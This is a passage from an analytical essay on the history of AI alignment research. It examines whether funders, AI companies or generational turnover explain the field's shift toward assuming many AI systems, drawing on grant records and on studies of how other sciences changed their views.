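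The table covers only a small part of what these funders spent, so it isn't enough to work out a percentage for the whole field. It does show that Macroscopic, a mid-sized funder with a strong interest in the subject, mattered far more to specialist work than its size would suggest. Its two 2021 grants were worth $18 million, more than twice the Future of Life Institute's entire 2015 programme.

Only the 2015 programme in the table was early enough to have started the change. Its grants averaged about $189,000, so if ten of the 37 projects assumed many systems, they would have received about $1.9 million, slightly more than the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to spend in 2021. If none did, that would rule out the best early candidate for the funding explanation. Someone could find out in a day or two by reading the project summaries.

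Open Philanthropy's most relevant grant was $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the centre's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy had mixed feelings about the foundation's work because it thought that speculative research on future suffering could backfire if people communicated it carelessly. A major aim of the grant was to encourage a greater emphasis on goals that people with different values share. That aim concerns cooperation between people and has no particular connection to the number of AIs.

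The centre also worked with Nick Beckstead, one of the grant's investigators, on guidelines for discussing such subjects. The guidelines advised people worried about extreme suffering to consider stressing moral cooperation and to focus on practical questions where possible. The centre later renewed its commitment to them after speaking to Open Philanthropy staff. This is the clearest case of a funder influencing researchers' language. The guidelines may have helped the many-system framing a little, since "cooperation between AIs" is easier to discuss in public than astronomical suffering. But the centre was studying bargaining between AIs before it agreed to the guidelines, so they can't be the reason it chose the subject.

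### Grant programmes of 2025 and 2026

Recent calls are much more explicit. The 2026 call offers grants of up to $1 million for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners, including realistic test environments and ways to monitor agents after companies deploy them. If the foundation spends the full $10 million, this one round will distribute about three times as much as all the research grants it had listed by the end of 2024. That is still modest by government standards. Delaney and colleagues report that ARIA put £59 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, a goal that makes sense whether there is one AI or many.

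Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* goes further by asking for ways to help AI systems coordinate without giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* introduced more specific descriptions of the research the foundation would fund. Applicants have a good reason to describe their work in terms of many systems, whatever they privately expect.

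This could make the many-system framing look more popular than it is. Someone could test for the effect by comparing applicants' proposals with their earlier papers to see whether their methods changed along with their vocabulary. Even a large effect would apply only to the last stage of the change, because by 2025 the main agendas had existed for years and funders were responding to agents that companies had already begun to sell.

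### What AI companies gain

AI companies also have reasons to prefer the assumption that there will be many powerful systems. A company that sells agents needs many customers to run them, and regulators may find it less alarming as one of several competitors than as the possible owner of a single dominant system. But investors who expect a single winner may pay more for a share of the company they think will win, which gives companies a reason to prefer the opposite assumption.

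Delaney and colleagues examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fit it best. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, while 31 were about making better use of human feedback and 19 were about understanding the inner workings of models. If the companies had used their research budgets to promote the many-system framing, we might expect many papers on it.

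The zero is a little misleading because the search missed some relevant papers whose titles lacked the right keywords or whose first authors worked elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues mention four such papers from 2022 and 2023 by DeepMind employees, including one on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. Adding all four would raise the share to just under 5%. Companies may also keep some research private. These figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that companies were pushing safety researchers towards work on many systems.

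Delaney and colleagues give plausible reasons for the lack of interest. People know which developer to blame when one AI causes harm, but responsibility is unclear when several companies' AIs cause harm together. This makes each company's reputation less vulnerable and effective regulation less likely. Companies would also have to cooperate to test their systems against one another, and might worry about competition law or trade secrets. But agents that work well together are more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues still didn't expect companies' incentives to study multi-agent safety to become much stronger.

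Two years later, Google DeepMind was a partner in the 2026 call and Google's charitable arm supported it, which suggests the forecast was too pessimistic, at least for Google. According to the call's announcement, market forces will solve some of the problems of interacting agents but not others. Companies may therefore be paying for work that none of them would do alone.

Commercial interests could also have influenced research through people and investments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the foundation's prospective trustees in 2021, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer is a trustee now. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic, partly on the centre's advice. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts the funder's 2025 grants at around $30 million, and Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its grants and investments together at up to $100 million a year. A funder that owns part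 of an AI company has a financial interest in how people think about AI. But the centre was interested in conflict between AIs before Anthropic existed, and nothing published shows that the investment affected anyone's choice of research.

The influence of DeepMind's payroll is harder to dismiss. The company employed multi-agent researchers long before it had agents to sell, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* came mostly from these researchers. Managers may have thought the research would lead to better products, or may simply have let talented people study what interested them. Either way, the company paid for much of the expertise that cooperative AI later used, although most of the researchers did not intend to change the alignment field.

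### What only the funders know

The published dates are good evidence that Macroscopic didn't start the many-system framing, and that it paid for much of the specialist work after 2021. The programmes of 2025 and 2026 came after the shift to this framing. The evidence is much weaker for 2015 to 2019, when the framing was spreading and few funders recorded whether a project involved one AI or many.

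Private messages from 2019 and 2020 between Macroscopic, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Dafoe could fill some of the gaps in the grant records by showing when they first discussed a large commitment and whether anyone changed a research plan as a result. DeepMind's managers could explain why they let seven employees spend time on a research agenda about cooperation.

Rejected applications would be even more useful. If people whom the foundation narrowly turned down went on to study many systems anyway, its grants mostly helped research that would have happened without them. If they went back to other subjects, the money did more to create the research, and someone could estimate how much by comparing them with applicants who barely succeeded. The foundation asks whether work is "likely to be done anyway" before funding it, so it has its own reason to find out what happened to the people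 it refused.

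## Studies of how other sciences changed their views

Historians and economists have used other sciences to test some claims that are hard to check in alignment research. Biomedicine is especially well documented because American academics in the field get most of their funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which keeps detailed records of who applies.

### Planck's principle and Darwin's contemporaries

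The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. This idea, known as Planck's principle, is an extreme form of the "new people" explanation, in which nobody changes their mind and a field changes only as fast as its members leave.

In 1978 Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the principle on the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* came out, to 1869, and found that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted the theory. But other summaries of the study report that those who rejected the theory were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it.

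These two descriptions are closer than they seem. Suppose a quarter of the scientists rejected the theory, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the whole group's ages was 14 years. A ten-year gap in average age between the two camps would then account for just under 10% of the variation in who accepted the theory. Age would make some difference but would be a poor way to guess a particular scientist's opinion.

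Another study that Hektoen International describes even found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. One possible reason is that a scientist with a secure reputation risks less by backing a theory that may turn out to be wrong, while a junior one is safer waiting until it is respectable. If so, established researchers should be among the first to support a risky idea, with newcomers more common among its later supporters. The many-system framing followed roughly this order. Critch and Christiano were already in the field when they argued for parts of it, and many of the specialists arrived after the framing had a name and some funding.

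*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in the life sciences is usually the head of the laboratory, were the most likely to do so. But a young researcher needs a topic that nobody has exhausted, and can work on a disputed idea without believing it. The result is therefore better evidence about who would study the possibility of many powerful AI systems than about who would expect it.

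Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier tests have given little support to the claim that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They suggest that scientists have too much to lose by resisting such a theory once it appears. In ordinary research, new truths are less obvious, so rivalry and reputation can have more influence.

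The question of how many powerful AIs there will be is more like ordinary research in this respect. Darwin's contemporaries could examine fossils and living species, but nobody can yet observe how a race to build AI that could take over the world turns out, so alignment's founders had less reason to change their minds than Victorian naturalists did. The Darwin study shows that age need not stop scientists from accepting a new theory, but people probably change their minds about forecasts less often than the study suggests.

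### What happened when star scientists died

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's principle on ordinary research by studying what happened to small areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist died. They began with 12,935 elite scientists, chosen mainly for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that the laboratories of these 452 scientists had published in the scientist's last five years, a program found the articles with the most similar keywords and wording. The study counted each paper and its similar articles as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist.

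Some of these subfields would have grown or shrunk anyway, so the researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields around stars who were still alive. They matched each dead star's paper with papers by living stars of similar age, published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any later difference.

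| Papers published in the subfield | Change after a star's death, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| All papers, excluding the star's own | +5.2%, but possibly due to chance |
| Papers by the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Papers by people who had never collaborated with the star | +8.6% |
| Non-collaborators' papers that didn't cite the star | +16% |
| Non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% for their year | +38% |

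The effects grew over time. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reported that after five years large parts of these fields had essentially turned over. That is too strong if it means most of the people were new. Collaborators had originally written only about 11% of the papers, and the average effects in the table would reduce their share to a little over 8%. Doubling both effects would still leave it at about 6%. The deaths changed the direction of these subfields more than the size of the two groups.

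Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Many had already published in other areas. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their total output didn't rise, so they must have written less about their old subjects. Dafoe and his co-authors were similar newcomers, but they set out a new problem instead of working on alignment's main question.

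Azoulay told Undark that the study couldn't show whether the newcomers in biomedicine were turning against the dead star scientists, and the economists hadn't asked them. A separate measure, based on whether later papers that cited the newcomers' work also cited the work it built on, suggested that they had not radically disrupted their subfields. Like the counts of alignment papers, the study measures what people published, which may differ from what they believed.

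Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels, and another three edited journals. Yet non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited stars, compared with 4% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Among the more heavily cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 14% in the subfields of those with relatively few collaborators on funding panels. There was no sign of growth where more collaborators sat on panels, though that estimate is very rough. These comparisons are only correlations, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

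Alignment research changed without any such deaths, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both alive and working while the many-system framing spread. If famous founders deter outsiders in alignment too, the small and close-knit early field may have kept out people with other assumptions, as Critch's story suggests. The deterrent would have weakened once people could study AI risk at DeepMind or a university without needing the founders' approval.

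Macroscopic's advisers at the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted more many-system research, so their influence over funding helped newcomers who shared that interest. Having few funders could otherwise make a field harder to enter, since a handful of advisers can influence who gets paid. The life-science study therefore supports the idea that outsiders can redirect a field, but its 8.6% figure can't be used to estimate how much they did so in alignment.

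### How much turnover can do in a growing field

Unlike the formula from economics, neither the Darwin study nor the star study splits a change of opinion between stayers and entrants. But arithmetic limits how much entrants could contribute. In a field of constant size where everyone works for 40 years and careers are evenly spread, 2.5% of the members retire each year and beginners replace them, so after ten years a quarter of the field is new. If nobody believed an idea at the start and no stayer changes their mind, the share who believe it after ten years can't be above 25%, even if every newcomer does. Any faster change requires some stayers to change their minds.

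The limit is much higher for alignment research. McAleese roughly estimates that there were about 50 technical researchers in 2015 and 300 in 2022, so at least five sixths of those in 2022 had arrived since 2015. Even if no founder changed their mind, newcomers could have raised support for an idea from zero to 83% of the field. In the field of constant size, seven years of turnover could have raised it to only 17.5%.

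If newcomers were only 30 percentage points more likely than stayers to hold the idea, their arrival would have raised the share of researchers who held it by 25 points in alignment and by about 5 points in the field of constant size.

A rapid change of opinion is therefore strong evidence that existing researchers changed their minds in a mature science, but very weak evidence of this in alignment. The calculation doesn't show that alignment's newcomers thought differently, and the differences could be large or small. In an established science, the older generation trains most of its replacements for years and probably passes on some of its assumptions. Someone who came to alignment from economics or multi-agent research had different teachers, while someone who joined after years of reading LessWrong may have absorbed much the same views as the founders.

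Age is also a poor measure of how new someone is to a field. Studies of Planck's principle usually compare older scientists with younger ones, but a professor can enter alignment at 50, and some of the people who have been in the field longest joined as students. The finding that age explains little about who accepts a theory therefore doesn't rule out a large difference in views between alignment's newcomers and its founders.

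### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives the best estimate of how much funding can change what scientists study. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside money for a particular subject and invites applications. Myers, an economist at Harvard, examined which of roughly 140,000 potential applicants responded to each invitation. Of the more than 20 million possible pairs of a scientist and an invitation, about 1 in 1,800 led to an application.

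A computer program measured how closely each invitation matched the scientist's earlier publications. Scientists were more likely to apply if the match was close or the NIH offered more money, so Myers could work out how much extra money would make up for a worse match. Myers also accounted for how many competitors each scientist would expect, since more money attracts more applicants.

Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in the funding they could expect. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the summary of an earlier draft, which put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change of topic. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus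 related to HIV.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists' decisions to apply for grants depended much more on how close the topic was to their past work than on the money. Being in the top percentile for closeness had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted grants therefore tend to attract people whose work is already very close to the topic. The grants to Conitzer and Wellman fit this pattern because both already studied strategic interaction.

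Newcomers without an established line of research should be cheaper to bring into a field. Funding for Conitzer's laboratory was about $109,000 a year per full-time equivalent. At that rate, Macroscopic's $15 million commitment could support 34 people for four years. If it took four times as much money to shift each established researcher's work slightly, the same sum would shift the work of only eight. This is a crude use of the estimate, which concerns the funding scientists expect when they apply, not the cost of employing them. Still, it suggests that funders will usually get more work on a topic by supporting students than by trying to redirect their supervisors.

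Alignment researchers could be easier to draw to new topics than biomedical researchers. A biomedical researcher who changes topics may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, while someone who studies game theory can change problems without buying anything. A biomedical researcher can also ignore an NIH invitation to work on a particular topic and apply for an ordinary grant on a topic of their own. An alignment researcher who depends on two or three grantmakers has fewer alternatives.

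The NIH also tends to use these invitations for neglected subjects, which scientists may avoid for reasons unrelated to their past work. If so, Myers explains, the estimate could understate scientists' willingness to change subjects. Some alignment researchers were already interested in problems involving many AI systems, so a funder might not have had to pay as much.

But many people work on alignment because they think a particular problem threatens humanity, and they may not switch to another for a larger grant. This probably applies most to the founders. For a student who cares about AI risk but hasn't chosen a problem, a scholarship could easily determine whether they study one system or many.

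A temporary grant may not change a field for long either. In a draft of Myers's paper, quoted in Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers expected lasting changes to need much larger and sustained investments. Macroscopic has supported cooperative AI for years, so it had a better chance of building a lasting specialism than a single round of grants would have.

None of these estimates measures belief. A virologist can move from Zika to dengue without changing their mind about either disease. The high cost of changing topics is good evidence that modest grants didn't move many established researchers from single-system to many-system work, but it is much weaker evidence about what those researchers expected to happen.

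Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. A funder that names a topic can therefore change who applies, even if very few of the people who would have applied anyway change their plans.
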